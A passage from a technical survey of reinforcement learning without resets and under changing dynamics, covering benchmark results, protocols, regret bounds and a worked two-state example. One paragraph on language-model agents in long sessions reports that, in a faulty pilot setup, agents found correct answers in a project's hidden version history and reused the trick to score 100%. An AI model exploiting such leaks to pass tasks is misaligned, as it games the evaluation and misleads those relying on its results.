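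An agent still needs outside help to undo some mistakes. A robot arm can always reopen a door, but it may push an object out of reach. For such cases, Sharma and colleagues add an action that asks for help. Each request uses up part of a fixed budget, and training ends when the budget runs out. The agent therefore has to learn which states are worth using some of the budget to escape.

### What happens as resets become rare

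Sharma and colleagues tested a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), on two simulated animals, varying the interval between resets from 1,000 to 200,000 steps. Performance fell sharply on both as resets became rarer, but for different reasons.

The first animal, a cheetah, runs on an endless plane. It never needs to go back, so in theory the time between resets should not matter. Sharma and colleagues attribute its poorer learning to the long chain of value estimates, each depending on the next, that builds up over a long run. They broke the chain by using only the immediate reward as the training target at every 1,000th step, and the cheetah learned well again. This didn't help the second animal, a fish that swims to a fixed goal. Once the fish has arrived, it has to swim away before it can practise reaching the goal again.

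A common remedy is to learn two controllers. The forward controller attempts the task, and the backward controller returns the agent to the starting states, replacing an outside reset. The designer must decide when to switch between them. Patil and colleagues argue that an agent wastes time if it keeps practising where it is already competent. Their agent estimates its competence as $\gamma^n$, where $n$ is the number of steps it needs to reach its current goal. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 0.90 for a goal 10 steps away and 0.13 for one 200 steps away. The higher the estimate, the more likely the agent is to switch controllers early.

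Patil and colleagues also found that the agent should not treat a switch between controllers as the end of the task. If it does, the forward controller underestimates the values of states where switches are common. Those states depend partly on what the backward controller does, so the forward controller's learning targets then shift whenever the backward controller changes. Pardo and colleagues' distinction between a real ending and an interruption applies here, where the agent itself causes the interruptions.

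Learned resets work on some tasks and fail on others. Sharma and colleagues compared several such methods on six simulated robot tasks, with an outside reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. The best method was as good at closing a door as an agent that was reset every 300 steps. The frequently reset agent also reached a perfect score at inserting a peg, but no other method scored above 0.02 on that task.

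Sharma and colleagues also found that agents trained with frequent resets stayed near the starting and goal states, while the other agents drifted into corners and far from the goal. One advantage of this wider experience was that scores fell less when agents were tested on the mug task from random starting positions. They fell by 2% and 14% for two methods with learned resets, and by 37% for the agent trained with frequent resets.

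### A stricter protocol

Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, propose a stricter test. It is the first of ten properties that they would like continual agents and their evaluations to have. It has three conditions:

- the agent receives no labels for tasks and no signals that a task has begun or ended;
- it has one uninterrupted lifetime, without resets that restore an earlier state or erase the consequences of its actions;
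- it keeps learning throughout that lifetime.

None of these conditions implies the others. The first still allows instructions. For example, a person may ask a robot for coffee, as long as the request doesn't reveal a task label or boundary defined by the experimenter. The agent may also divide its experience into tasks itself.

Sharma and colleagues' formalism is looser, because it permits occasional resets and has no rule about task labels. The deployment score also violates the second and third conditions, because it measures a frozen policy from a fresh start. The continuing score is compatible with all three conditions if $\epsilon = 0$.

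Meinert and colleagues count a boundary between episodes only if the agent or its learning algorithm uses the boundary signal, or if the reset restores a state, allows repeated sampling or erases consequences. An experimenter can therefore divide a log into episodes afterwards without breaking the protocol.

The protocol is demanding, but small experiments have followed it. Meinert and colleagues cite one by Anand and Precup, in which an agent learned in a single run through a grid world that never reset. The rewards for different objects changed on a schedule, and the agent received no signal when they did.

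A problem can meet these three conditions without being continual in Abel and colleagues' sense. For example, a thermostat in an unchanging building could meet them by updating its estimates forever, even after the updates stopped being useful.

### Standard algorithms in continuing tasks

Wan and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how standard algorithms perform on continuing tasks. They built 21 such tasks from popular benchmarks. Fifteen use simulated robots: five have no resets, five reset when the robot falls or flips over, and five let the agent decide when to reset. The other six are Atari games that restart when the player runs out of lives. Wan and colleagues tested DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO on the robots, and DQN, SAC and PPO on the games. They ran each algorithm ten times on each task, with 3 million steps per run for robots and 5 million for games.

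The tasks without resets contain no permanent traps. Wan and colleagues chose robots that can recover from any position, and widened the range of the Ant robot's legs so that it could right itself after flipping over. Even so, none of the four algorithms learned to swim, stand up or walk reasonably well in most runs on the Swimmer, HumanoidStandup and modified Ant tasks. They did better on Reacher, where a robot arm reaches for targets, and Pusher, where an arm pushes objects. On Reacher, however, PPO mostly missed the targets, and DDPG's performance collapsed in half its runs after it had learned a decent policy.

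To test whether the lack of resets was the cause, Wan and colleagues added random resets with a probability of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 per step. The table shows how much the best of these three rates improved the final reward, measured relative to an agent that acts at random.

| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 370% | 465% | 1,384% | 9% |
| HumanoidStandup | 35% | 47% | 201% | 13% |
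| Modified Ant | 37% | 46% | 150% | 34% |
| Reacher | – | 0.6% | 5% | 3% |
| Pusher | 2% | −1% | −0.4% | 0.4% |

DDPG on Reacher has no figure because, without resets, it did worse than random actions. Picking the best of three reset rates exaggerates the gains a little, but resets clearly helped a lot on the three tasks that the algorithms had failed to learn, and made little difference on the other two.

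When Wan and colleagues examined individual runs on HumanoidStandup, they found that a DDPG agent without resets stayed close to the ground for most of the first million steps. It could have stood up, but its random exploration was too weak to discover how. When the agent had resets, they moved it out of that position.

Swimmer had a less obvious problem. The simulator records the angle of the robot's front tip without limits, so the value doesn't wrap around after a full turn. In one TD3 run without resets, the angle drifted from 0 to about −50 radians, or eight full turns. A full turn leaves the robot's posture unchanged, but it gives the neural network an input outside the range it was trained on. Random resets kept returning the angle to that range.

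To test this explanation, Wan and colleagues gave the agent the same angles wrapped into a single turn, from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. The physics and the best achievable reward stayed the same, and there were still no resets. Performance improved by 1,608% for DDPG, 347% for TD3 and 1,027% for SAC. Much of the benefit of resets on this task therefore came from limiting the range of inputs, and a better description of the state could also limit that range.

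Wan and colleagues chose the best settings by comparing rewards at the end of complete runs. Meinert and colleagues object to this common practice because an agent with only one life could not do it. The results without resets may therefore be somewhat better than such an agent could achieve.

### When the agent can use resets

In the tasks with a reset after each fall, the objective changes how the agent behaves. In the continuing version, the agent loses 10 points at each reset and later rewards still count. In the episodic version, it maximizes only the reward before the reset. Wan and colleagues trained agents on each version, then ran them all in the continuing one. On Humanoid, a walking robot, the SAC agent trained on the continuing version earned 8.0 per step and fell 164 times in 10,000 steps. The one trained on the episodic version fell about once but earned only 6.2 per step.

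Agents did not always have to fall often to earn a high reward. When Wan and colleagues raised the cost of a reset from 1 to 100, SAC's falls on Humanoid dropped from 215 to 2, while its reward before subtracting those costs stayed at 7.6 per step. TD3's reward on the same task rose from 6.2 to 7.8. The reset cost is part of the problem's definition, but it also affects how well an imperfect algorithm learns, so a designer might have to tune it.

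An agent that controls its own resets can in theory do at least as well as one with fixed reset rules, because it could learn to follow the same rules. The results were mixed. PPO did better on two robots when it controlled the resets, but all four algorithms did considerably worse on Humanoid. DDPG reset the Humanoid robot about 3,100 times in 10,000 steps and earned a reward of 4.1 per step, less than the 4.6 or so that random actions earn in the version with automatic resets. An agent that controls its resets has to learn when it can't recover from a fall, and it also spends time in fallen positions that automatic resets would have ended.

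### Large discount factors and shifted rewards

Wan and colleagues also tested how the algorithms respond to two changes that should be harmless in a continuing task. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 brings the discounted objective closer to the average return, their measure of performance. Adding 100 to every reward raises every policy's gain by 100, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

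The larger discount factor lowered performance in 53 of the 60 combinations of robot task and algorithm. On Humanoid with automatic resets, performance fell by 42% to 75%. The main exceptions were on Swimmer, where three of the four algorithms improved, two of them by about 700%, but from a very low level. Adding 100 to the rewards was even more harmful, lowering performance in 59 of the 60 cases. With this shift, three algorithms did worse than random actions on the same Humanoid task. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the shift adds 10,000 to every value the agent has to learn.

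Reward centring, which subtracts an estimate of the average reward, removed nearly all the performance loss caused by shifted rewards. On Humanoid, the loss fell to between 2% and 8%. Without any shift, centring raised the average reward during learning by 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO, averaged over the 15 robot tasks. But without the Swimmer task, SAC's average improvement is only about 7%.

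Centring was less successful against large discount factors. On Humanoid with automatic resets, it reduced the performance loss from raising $\gamma$ to 0.999, but a loss of 3% to 13% remained. On the modified Ant without resets, three of the four algorithms lost about as much with centring as without it. Naik and colleagues had a better result on a small queueing problem, where performance remained good even at $\gamma = 1$. Centring doesn't help a robot discover how to stand up, and Wan and colleagues suggest that the tasks without resets were already too hard for the algorithms at $\gamma = 0.99$ and that a longer effective horizon made them harder still.

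### A guarantee for a single run

Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2024) proved in *NEORL* that an agent can learn from a single run without resets, even in systems with continuous states and nonlinear dynamics. Their agent keeps a statistical model of the dynamics that includes the uncertainty of each prediction. It plans optimistically within that uncertainty and replans once it has gathered enough new information. Its regret over $T$ steps is at most of order $\Gamma_T\sqrt{T}$, where $\Gamma_T$ measures how difficult the dynamics are to learn from $T$ observations. For many smooth systems, $\Gamma_T$ grows slowly enough that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

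Without resets, the proof needs another way to keep the system from running out of control. Sukhija and colleagues assume that each state has an "energy", and that under every allowed policy the expected energy after a step is at most a constant plus a fixed fraction of the current energy. If the constant is 1 and the fraction is 0.9, the bound on the expected energy approaches 10, wherever the system starts. They argue that the assumption is realistic for engineered systems, whose motors have limited power.

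In experiments without resets, the agent approached the best possible average cost on all the tested systems, usually within about 1,000 steps. These systems included a simulated soft robot arm with 58 state dimensions and 12 action dimensions. But the tested version replanned at fixed intervals and looked only a limited number of steps ahead, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to it. For a commonly used class of smooth models, $\Gamma_T$ can grow as $(\log T)^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the total number of state and action dimensions. For the robot arm, $d = 70$, which makes the bound far too large to explain success after 1,000 steps.

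### Language-model agents that keep their history

Language-model agents now work without resets in a different sense. A coding assistant may handle several requests in one session, keeping its conversation and files, whereas most benchmarks start a new session for every task. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini et al., 2026) compares the two approaches on the same tasks with the same grading. It uses two benchmarks, GAIA2, in which the agent is a personal assistant that completes up to 20 tasks on a simulated phone, and SWE-Bench Pro, in which it fixes up to 40 problems in a software project.

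The effect of working in one long session on accuracy depended on the model. DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points on average, with losses of 5 to 6 points in all three test sets, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within 2 points of their usual averages. A model can become less reliable even when its average barely changes. On the software tasks, GPT-5.4's average success rate fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

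All three models did less work per task, generating 20% to 60% less text on the software tasks. Part of this was useful adaptation, since they no longer had to explore familiar code. But old assumptions also persisted. On GAIA2, one agent wrote a script that stopped fetching contacts after 130 records, then reused it on later tasks with the same limit. Runs with such fixed limits succeeded 77% of the time, against 87% for runs whose scripts checked that they had retrieved everything. The tasks in the two groups may have differed in difficulty, so the scripts may not account for the whole difference.

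In the main tests, the software summarized older parts of the conversation once it approached 200,000 tokens, the small units of text a language model processes. Keeping more of the history by raising this limit to a million tokens made all three models less accurate on the software tasks, and DeepSeek v4 Pro's loss grew to 15 points.

Froger and colleagues then tried training a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, for long sessions. Their method, *Seq-RL*, starts from a saved session of about 100,000 tokens and gives the agent six more tasks. The reward for each task depends on its own result and on the results of the later ones. The training used only personal-assistant tasks, so SWE-Bench Pro tested whether the skill would transfer:

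| Training | Success in separate sessions | Success in one long session | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.8% | 25.6% | 20.2 |
| Single tasks, fresh sessions | 46.3% | 24.4% | 21.9 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | 6.3 |
| Six tasks, fresh session | 47.6% | 36.9% | 10.7 |
| Seq-RL: six tasks after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% | 6.0 |

Seq-RL reduced the gap to 6.0 points, compared with 21.9 for training on single tasks in fresh sessions. Most of this gain seems to have come from practising with a long history (third row). The sequence of six tasks added little accuracy, but across the three test sets, the Seq-RL agent generated 21% to 41% less text than the agent trained on single tasks after a long history.

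The model's weights change during this training but stay fixed during the test sessions, when the agent adapts only through the text in its context and the files it has saved. This still satisfies Meinert and colleagues' condition that learning continues, because they count changes to memory as well as to weights. Under Abel and colleagues' definition, whether the agent continues to learn depends on the choice of agent basis, the set of fixed behaviours the agent searches among.

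These sessions do not fully meet the other two conditions. The agent receives each task separately, and on SWE-Bench Pro the experimenters restore the project's code to a set version before each one. Only the agent's history carries over between tasks, but that can be enough to greatly change the outcome. In a pilot run with a faulty setup, agents discovered they could find the correct solutions in the project's hidden version history. They remembered this and reached a 100% success rate by the third task. Agents in separate sessions never exploited the fault, because they lost what they had discovered whenever a new session began.

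### The difficulty remains when the dynamics are fixed

Sharma and colleagues stress that learning without resets is hard even when the tasks and the dynamics stay the same. The failures in Wan and colleagues' Swimmer, HumanoidStandup and modified Ant tasks are good evidence for this. The dynamics never changed and the robots could recover from any position, so neither changing dynamics nor irreversible mistakes can explain the failures.

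The agent's experience does change. Its policy affects which states it visits, so each policy update also changes the data it learns from. Frequent resets limit this drift by supplying new experience from the same starting states. Without them, the Swimmer agent kept reaching angles that its network had never been trained on, although the same physical laws applied at every angle.

A fall in reward is therefore weak evidence that the environment has changed. Meinert and colleagues point out that a hidden reset can also make stable dynamics look inconsistent, as when a resource that the agent has used up suddenly reappears. If an experimenter removes resets and changes the dynamics at the same time, they cannot tell from a drop in performance which change caused it.

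## How transition dynamics change, and how the change is modelled

When the rules of an environment do change, we can write it as a sequence of MDPs, one for each time step:

$$M_t = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P_t, r_t), \qquad t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

The states and actions stay the same, while the transition dynamics $P_t$ and the rewards $r_t$ may change from step to step. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) notes that operations researchers have long studied such problems as *non-homogeneous MDPs*.

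The notation $P_t$ alone does not limit how the transition dynamics can change. The agent sees one transition drawn from $P_t$, and $P_{t+1}$ could be completely different. Choi, Yeung and Zhang point out in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* that learning is impossible if the changes have no regularity. Every useful model therefore restricts how the dynamics can change.

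### Khetarpal and colleagues' definition

Khetarpal and colleagues define the general continual reinforcement learning problem by six components, all of which may depend on time. Four are the parts of $M_t$, but here the sets of states and actions may also change. The other two are the set of possible observations, $\mathcal{O}_t$, and the function $x_t$ that turns states into observations. For example, if a thermostat's outdoor sensor fails, $x_t$ changes but the physics of the house does not.

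They classify problems by two properties. The *scope* is the set of components that change. The *driver* is what the change depends on:

| Driver | What the change depends on | In the two-state example |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Nothing changes | The path from A to B is always open |
| Passive | Events the agent does not influence | Floods close the path |
| Active | The agent's actions | Each trip wears the path down |
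| Hybrid | Both | Floods and wear |

The definition is broad enough to include problems with a stationary driver, where nothing changes, and an environment whose path closes once, at step 100, although an agent could stop learning soon afterwards. In the terminology used here, it describes environments that may be non-stationary, and it does not specify whether the best agents ever stop learning.

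Experiments usually cover only a small part of this range. Pan and colleagues note that benchmarks tend to use a sequence of tasks, each with fixed rules, and that often only the rewards and transition dynamics differ between tasks.

### Switches, drift and recurring regimes

The simplest restriction is that the rules stay fixed between occasional switches. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) writes this as

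$$P_t = P^{(i)} \quad \text{for } T_{i-1} < t \le T_i ,$$

with the same form for the rewards. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, built a test of this kind with a simulated running robot. Every million steps, they removed its front or back leg or restored it to normal. They told the agent when each change happened, which spares it the work of detecting the change.

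For slow drift, Khetarpal and colleagues require each component $f$ to satisfy $|f(i,t) - f(i,t')| < C\,|t-t'|$ for every input $i$ and some constant $C$. A probability can never change by more than 1, so with discrete steps any $C$ above 1 would allow the path to open and close at every step. A *variation budget* instead limits the total change over a run, whether sudden or gradual.

Suppose that "go" succeeds with probability $u$ and otherwise leaves the agent in A with nothing. An agent that always goes needs $1/u$ attempts on average to leave A, then spends one step in B and earns 3. Its average reward is

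$$\frac{3}{1/u + 1} = \frac{3u}{1+u},$$

which falls below the 1 it could earn by taking once $u$ is below $1/2$. If $u$ falls by 0.001 per step, an agent that reacts 100 steps late is by then losing only about 0.14 per step. After a sudden closure, the same agent would lose 1 at every step. But the drift is harder to detect. One failed trip reveals the closure of a path that always worked before, whereas it takes on the order of a hundred attempts to distinguish a success rate of 0.4 from one of 0.5.

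The type of change can also affect which learning methods work best. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) gradually varied the mass of simulated robots using a noisy sine wave. Methods that protect existing knowledge did better than methods that reset parts of the network so that it can keep learning. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the gradual change. Another possible reason is that a sine wave keeps returning to earlier values, so old knowledge becomes useful again. They also used non-periodic drift, but one version, an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, is also pulled back towards an average.

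When old conditions return, the agent can benefit from remembering them. Choi and colleagues give the example of an elevator system with a morning rush, an evening rush and quiet periods. A controller that only tracks current conditions has to relearn the evening rush each day.

Remembering old rules is less useful when the new ones permanently contradict them. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such changes from those that only extend the problem. The paper is about classification, but the distinction also applies to reinforcement learning. Everything the thermostat has learned about the old rooms remains true if the owner adds a wing to the building, but its old estimates of heat loss should be discarded if the owner removes the insulation.

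### Change caused by the agent or by other learners

Many methods for non-stationary environments assume that the change is passive, meaning that the agent's actions don't influence it, according to *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*. If the agent's actions do change the rules, adapting to the change can make matters worse. Suppose that people in an office open the windows when it gets too warm. A thermostat that responds to faster heat loss with more heating will cause them to open more windows. To do well, the thermostat has to predict how its heating will affect their behaviour.

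Other learners cause a similar problem. Let $b$ be another agent's action and $\pi_t(b \mid s)$ its policy at time $t$. The first agent then faces the dynamics

$$P_t(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi_t(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

In a game with two agents, the rules $P$ are fixed, but the transition function $P_t$ that the first agent faces also depends on the other agent's policy. If that policy is fixed, $P_t$ is the same at every step, and the first agent's problem is an ordinary MDP. If the other agent is learning, $P_t$ changes, partly in response to what the first agent does.

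*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where the agent can't see its opponent's actions, and so can't learn $P$ even from infinitely many episodes. The paper therefore uses a modest benchmark, the *minimax value*, which is the most the agent could guarantee itself against any opponent. Its algorithm's total shortfall from this benchmark over $K$ episodes grows only as $K^{2/3}$, so the shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

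### Why changed dynamics differ from changed rewards

The dynamics determine whether the agent can reach B, whatever the reward for being there. If the reward in B falls from 3 to 1, the agent's knowledge of the route is still correct. But if the path closes, "go" no longer leads to B, and predictions based on the agent's earlier experience of that action are wrong.

The *successor representation* separates the two kinds of knowledge. For a given policy, it records the expected number of future visits to each state, discounted by $\gamma$ per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that starts in A and always goes can expect 5.26 discounted visits to A, including the first, and 4.74 to B. Each visit to B earns a reward of 3, so the total is 14.2, the same value as before.

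- If the reward in B falls to 1, the agent can immediately recalculate the value as 4.74. "Always take" is worth 10, so the agent can switch without any further experience of the route.
- If the path closes, the correct figures become 10 visits to A and none to B. The stored figures are wrong, and new rewards cannot correct them.

*Uncertainty-aware transfer across tasks using hybrid model-based successor feature reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that these visit counts do not depend on the rewards but change whenever the transitions do. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the idea from individual states to features of states and points out that an agent needs to relearn only the part that changed.

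An agent is more adaptable if it stores one-step transitions as well as visit counts. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* simulates a task in which a barrier appears in a familiar maze. An agent that relied on stored visit counts failed to find the detour. An agent that also stored one-step transitions corrected its estimate of the single transition at the barrier, recalculated all its visit counts, and took the new shortest path on the next trial.

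Averaging works for rewards but not for dynamics. Suppose the path is always open, but B pays 3 half of the time and 0 the other half. The average payment is 1.5, which gives the correct value for "always go", 0.75 per step. Now suppose B always pays 3, but the path is open only half of the time, in long stretches. On average, "go" succeeds with probability $1/2$, and the formula $3u/(1+u)$ gives 1 per step. But the agent earns 1.5 per step while the path is open and 0 while it is closed, an average of 0.75, so the calculated value is wrong even though the estimated transition probability is right.

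Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, show how costly changing dynamics can be in the worst case. An adversary chooses the rules for each of $T$ episodes in advance, and regret compares the agent with the best fixed policy. Each episode has $K$ steps, with $S$ possible states and $A$ actions at each. If only the rewards change, earlier algorithms achieve regret of about $\sqrt{SAT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the dynamics change too, the best achievable rate is about

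$$\sqrt{(SA)^K\, T}.$$

With five states, two actions and ten steps, $(SA)^K$ is ten billion, so the guarantee is useless until the agent has played roughly that many episodes.

An earlier construction by Tian and colleagues, which works like a combination lock, shows where this exponential growth comes from. The agent makes $H$ choices between two actions and gets the high reward only if every choice matches a hidden code, which is the same in every episode. In each episode, the environment also rearranges the transitions at random, so that the next state looks like a coin toss whatever the agent does. Only the final reward carries any information about the code, so the agent has to search among $2^H$ possibilities, which is more than a million for $H = 20$. With fixed transitions, the agent could map the lock's few states and find the code much sooner.

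Few real environments are this hostile, but Wang and colleagues also show that even in milder cases, the best policy may need to remember what happened earlier in the episode, because this can reveal which rules are in force. In one small example with two sets of rules, the best policy that uses only the current state has an average loss of $2/5$, while a policy with memory has a loss of 0.

### From a changing environment to a hidden regime

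Whether an environment counts as changing depends on the choice of state, as with the thermostat's outdoor temperature, and can also depend on how we describe the rewards. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, give an example with two options. The first pays 1 with probability 0.8. For the second, a fair coin flip sets the payment probability to 0 or 1 at every step. No agent could tell the second option apart from one that always pays with probability 0.5, even though it is described as constantly changing. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a definition that depends only on what an agent can experience.

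The description also affects how we judge the agent. *Dynamic regret* can compare the agent with a benchmark that knows the result of each coin toss and would earn 0.9 per step. An agent without that knowledge can earn at most 0.8, so even the best one seems to lose 0.1 per step forever.

Khetarpal and colleagues show that any MDP with changing rewards and dynamics is equivalent to a fixed one in which time is an unobserved part of the state. As with a visible clock, however, the full state then never recurs. Choi and colleagues' *hidden-mode MDP* avoids this by assuming a small number of regimes, or modes. Each regime $m$ has its own dynamics $P_m$, and the environment switches from regime $m$ to regime $n$ with a fixed probability $X_{mn}$. If we treat the pair $(m, s)$ as the state, its transition probabilities are

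$$P\big((n,s') \mid (m,s),a\big) = X_{mn}\, P_m(s' \mid s,a).$$

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on time, so the changing MDP has become a fixed one in which the agent sees $s$ but not $m$. This is a *partially observable MDP* (POMDP).

This gives the problem a well-defined long-run average, provided the agent can't get trapped. The path whose open and closed periods kept getting ten times longer had no such average. The agent can also pool its data from all the periods in one regime, and reuse an old policy once it recognizes the regime. The model is also fairly compact. In the traffic-light problem Choi and colleagues used to test it, with 3 regimes, 8 states and 2 actions, it needs 393 numbers, while an unrestricted POMDP of the same size needs 1,152. They also learned it more accurately than the POMDP from the same amount of data.

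When the regime is hidden, the agent has to act on a *belief*, a probability for each regime, and beliefs vary continuously even if there are only two regimes. In *Regime Switching Bandits* (2020), even an oracle that knows every probability in the problem, but not the current regime, has to solve a Bellman equation over all possible beliefs. *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems* (Choi, Zhang and Yeung, 2001) notes that general POMDP methods can handle hidden modes in principle but are inefficient.

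A learner is worse off than the oracle because it must estimate each regime's rules from data that aren't labelled by regime. Choi and colleagues' method also assumes that the number of regimes is known. The fixed switching probability may not fit the actual switching pattern, since it implies that a closure that has lasted a year is no more likely to end tomorrow than one that began today. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes a variant that draws the length of each period from a more general distribution, which is more realistic but gives the agent more to learn.

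Finally, the agent may have to give up reward to find out which regime it is in. Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, studied this in mazes with moveable barriers. They note that calculating the ideal balance between exploring and using existing knowledge is generally intractable, so they use an approximation. The two-state example is small enough to work out by hand.

### A path that opens and closes

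We can extend the two-state example with a second regime in which "go" fails and leaves the agent in A with a reward of 0. The regime switches with probability 0.001 at each step, so each regime lasts 1,000 steps on average and the two are equally common. The agent knows all this but can't see which regime it is in.

Consider first an agent without memory that goes with probability $p$ whenever it is in A. It earns $(1+2p)/(1+p)$ per step while the path is open and $1-p$ while it is closed. Ignoring the few steps around each switch, the average is

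$$1 - \frac{p^2}{2(1+p)}.$$

"Always take" ($p = 0$) earns 1, "always go" ($p = 1$) earns 0.75, and no mixture of the two earns more than 1. An agent that could see the regime would earn 1.5 half the time and 1 the other half, so the most any agent could average is 1.25.

An agent with memory can get close to this ceiling. It keeps going until a trip fails, which shows that the path has closed. It then takes, but tests "go" every $n$ steps. This has two costs while the path is closed:

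- Each test earns 0 instead of 1, which costs $1/n$ per step.
- When the path reopens, the agent finds out $n/2$ steps later on average. It loses 0.5 on each of those steps, or $n/4$ per reopening. If $\sigma$ is the switching probability, this costs $\sigma n/4$ per step.

The total, $1/n + \sigma n/4$, is smallest when the two costs are equal:

$$n = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\sigma}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{0.001}} \approx 63.$$

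The agent then loses $\sqrt{\sigma}$, or about 0.032, per step while the path is closed. Since the path is closed half the time, it earns about $1.25 - 0.016 \approx 1.23$ per step.

| Steps between tests | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20 |
| 63 | 1.23 |
| 400 | 1.20 |
| Never tests again | 1 |

The exact interval between tests matters little. If the agent's estimate of the switching probability is four times too high, it tests twice as often as it should, and its average reward falls by only about 0.004.

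Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, observe that old evidence in a changing environment can become stale and later become useful again. Here, the agent can be almost certain right after a failed test that the path is closed, but after 63 steps there is about a 6% chance that it is open, so the agent tests again. When the path reopens, everything the agent knew about the trip to B is correct again.

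The agent has to give up reward to get this information because "take" reveals nothing about the regime. It yields a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in A whether the path is open or closed. The agent therefore notices a closure the next time it tries to go, but it might never notice a reopening. Sutton and Barto's textbook has a pair of maze problems with the same asymmetry, which *Worksheet 9* (2019) reproduces. In one, a barrier blocks the usual route after 1,000 steps. In the other, a shortcut opens after 3,000 steps. An agent that follows its usual route will run into the barrier but see no sign of the shortcut. Dyna-Q+, one of the algorithms tested on these mazes, adds a bonus that encourages exploration.

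The agent should never stop testing the path, because it may reopen after any failed test. If the path switched a hundredth as often, the agent would test only about every 630 steps, but it would still have to test forever. But the testing rule never changes, so whether the agent is still learning depends on which fixed behaviours we include in its agent basis.

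## Learning while the transition dynamics drift

The agent that tested the path every 63 steps knew both sets of rules and how often they switched. Most learners have to discover the current rules from experience and don't know how they will change next. Any bound on their loss requires some restriction on the changes, as *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) notes, and a common one is a *variation budget*, a limit on the total change over a run of $T$ steps. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, use one budget for rewards and one for transitions:

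$$B_r = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_{s,a} \big|r_{t+1}(s,a) - r_t(s,a)\big|, \qquad B_p = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_{s,a} \sum_{s'} \big|P_{t+1}(s' \mid s,a) - P_t(s' \mid s,a)\big|.$$

If the path from A to B closes, the probability that "go" leads to B falls from 1 to 0 and the probability of staying in A rises from 0 to 1, which uses 2 units of the transition budget. If the path closes gradually, with the probability of reaching B falling by 0.001 per step over 1,000 steps, the total is also 2 units. Because the budget counts only the largest change across states at each step, changing every state at once uses no more of it than an equal change in one state.

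*Dynamic regret* measures the agent's loss against a benchmark that follows the changes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(g_t^* - \mathbb{E}[r_t(s_t,a_t)]\big).$$

Here $g_t^*$ is the best gain (average return) the agent could achieve if the rules at step $t$ lasted forever. When the path closes for good at step 100, the benchmark drops from 1.5 to 1 per step, and an agent that keeps trying to go adds 1 to its regret at every step. In episodic problems, the benchmark is usually the best expected total reward for each episode.

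### Why the benchmark is not the true optimum

Each momentary environment's best gain is calculated as if that environment lasted forever, so the sum of these gains can differ from the highest total reward an agent could get in the changing environment. Suppose B gives a reward of 6 at even-numbered steps and 0 at odd-numbered ones. The momentary gains are 3 and 1, so the benchmark averages 2 per step. But an agent that knows the pattern can arrive in B at every even step and average 3.

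The benchmark can also be too high. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for staying in the left room at even steps or the right room at odd steps, and nothing for moving between them. The momentary gain is 1 at every step, because the agent could stay in the rewarding room forever if the rules stopped changing. Since the rules do change, the agent can collect a reward at most every other step, for an average of 0.5.

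A benchmark that is too high does not weaken a guarantee, since an agent that nearly matches it also nearly matches the true optimum. One that is too low makes the agent look better than it is. Cheung and colleagues therefore prove a one-sided bound. The true optimum exceeds the benchmark by at most

$$4(D_{\max}+1)\sqrt{(B_r + 2D_{\max}B_p)\,T},$$

where $D_{\max}$ is the largest diameter of any momentary MDP. The square root reflects the earlier result that under fixed rules an agent can beat the gain only by a bounded total. If the rules drift slowly, this is nearly true over long stretches, so there are few opportunities to profit from the changes.

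For example, let the success probability of "go" drift from 1 down to 0.1, and divide all rewards by 3 so that they lie between 0 and 1, as the bound requires. The diameter is at most 10, because the agent needs up to ten attempts on average to reach B. With $B_p$ equal to 1.8, the bound is $264\sqrt{T}$, or 0.26 per step after a million steps and 0.026 after 100 million. The bound does not cover a path that closes completely, because B is then unreachable and the diameter is infinite.

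Cheung and colleagues chose this benchmark because it splits into separate sums for separate stretches of time. The true optimum can't be split this way because each state depends on earlier actions. Their regret bound is larger than the possible gap between the benchmark and the true optimum, so measuring regret against the true optimum would not change the bound's order.

### Planning from a sliding window

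Their algorithm works on one unbroken run. It divides the run into intervals and follows one stationary policy in each. At the start of an interval, it does the following:

1. **Estimate.** From the last $W$ steps only, the agent averages the rewards and counts the transitions for each state and action.
2. **Build confidence sets.** It lists all the rewards and transition probabilities that lie close enough to those estimates. With $N$ visits to a state-action pair, the allowed distance shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$.
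3. **Plan optimistically.** Among all the models in these sets, it finds the one with the highest achievable gain, and adopts the best policy for that model.
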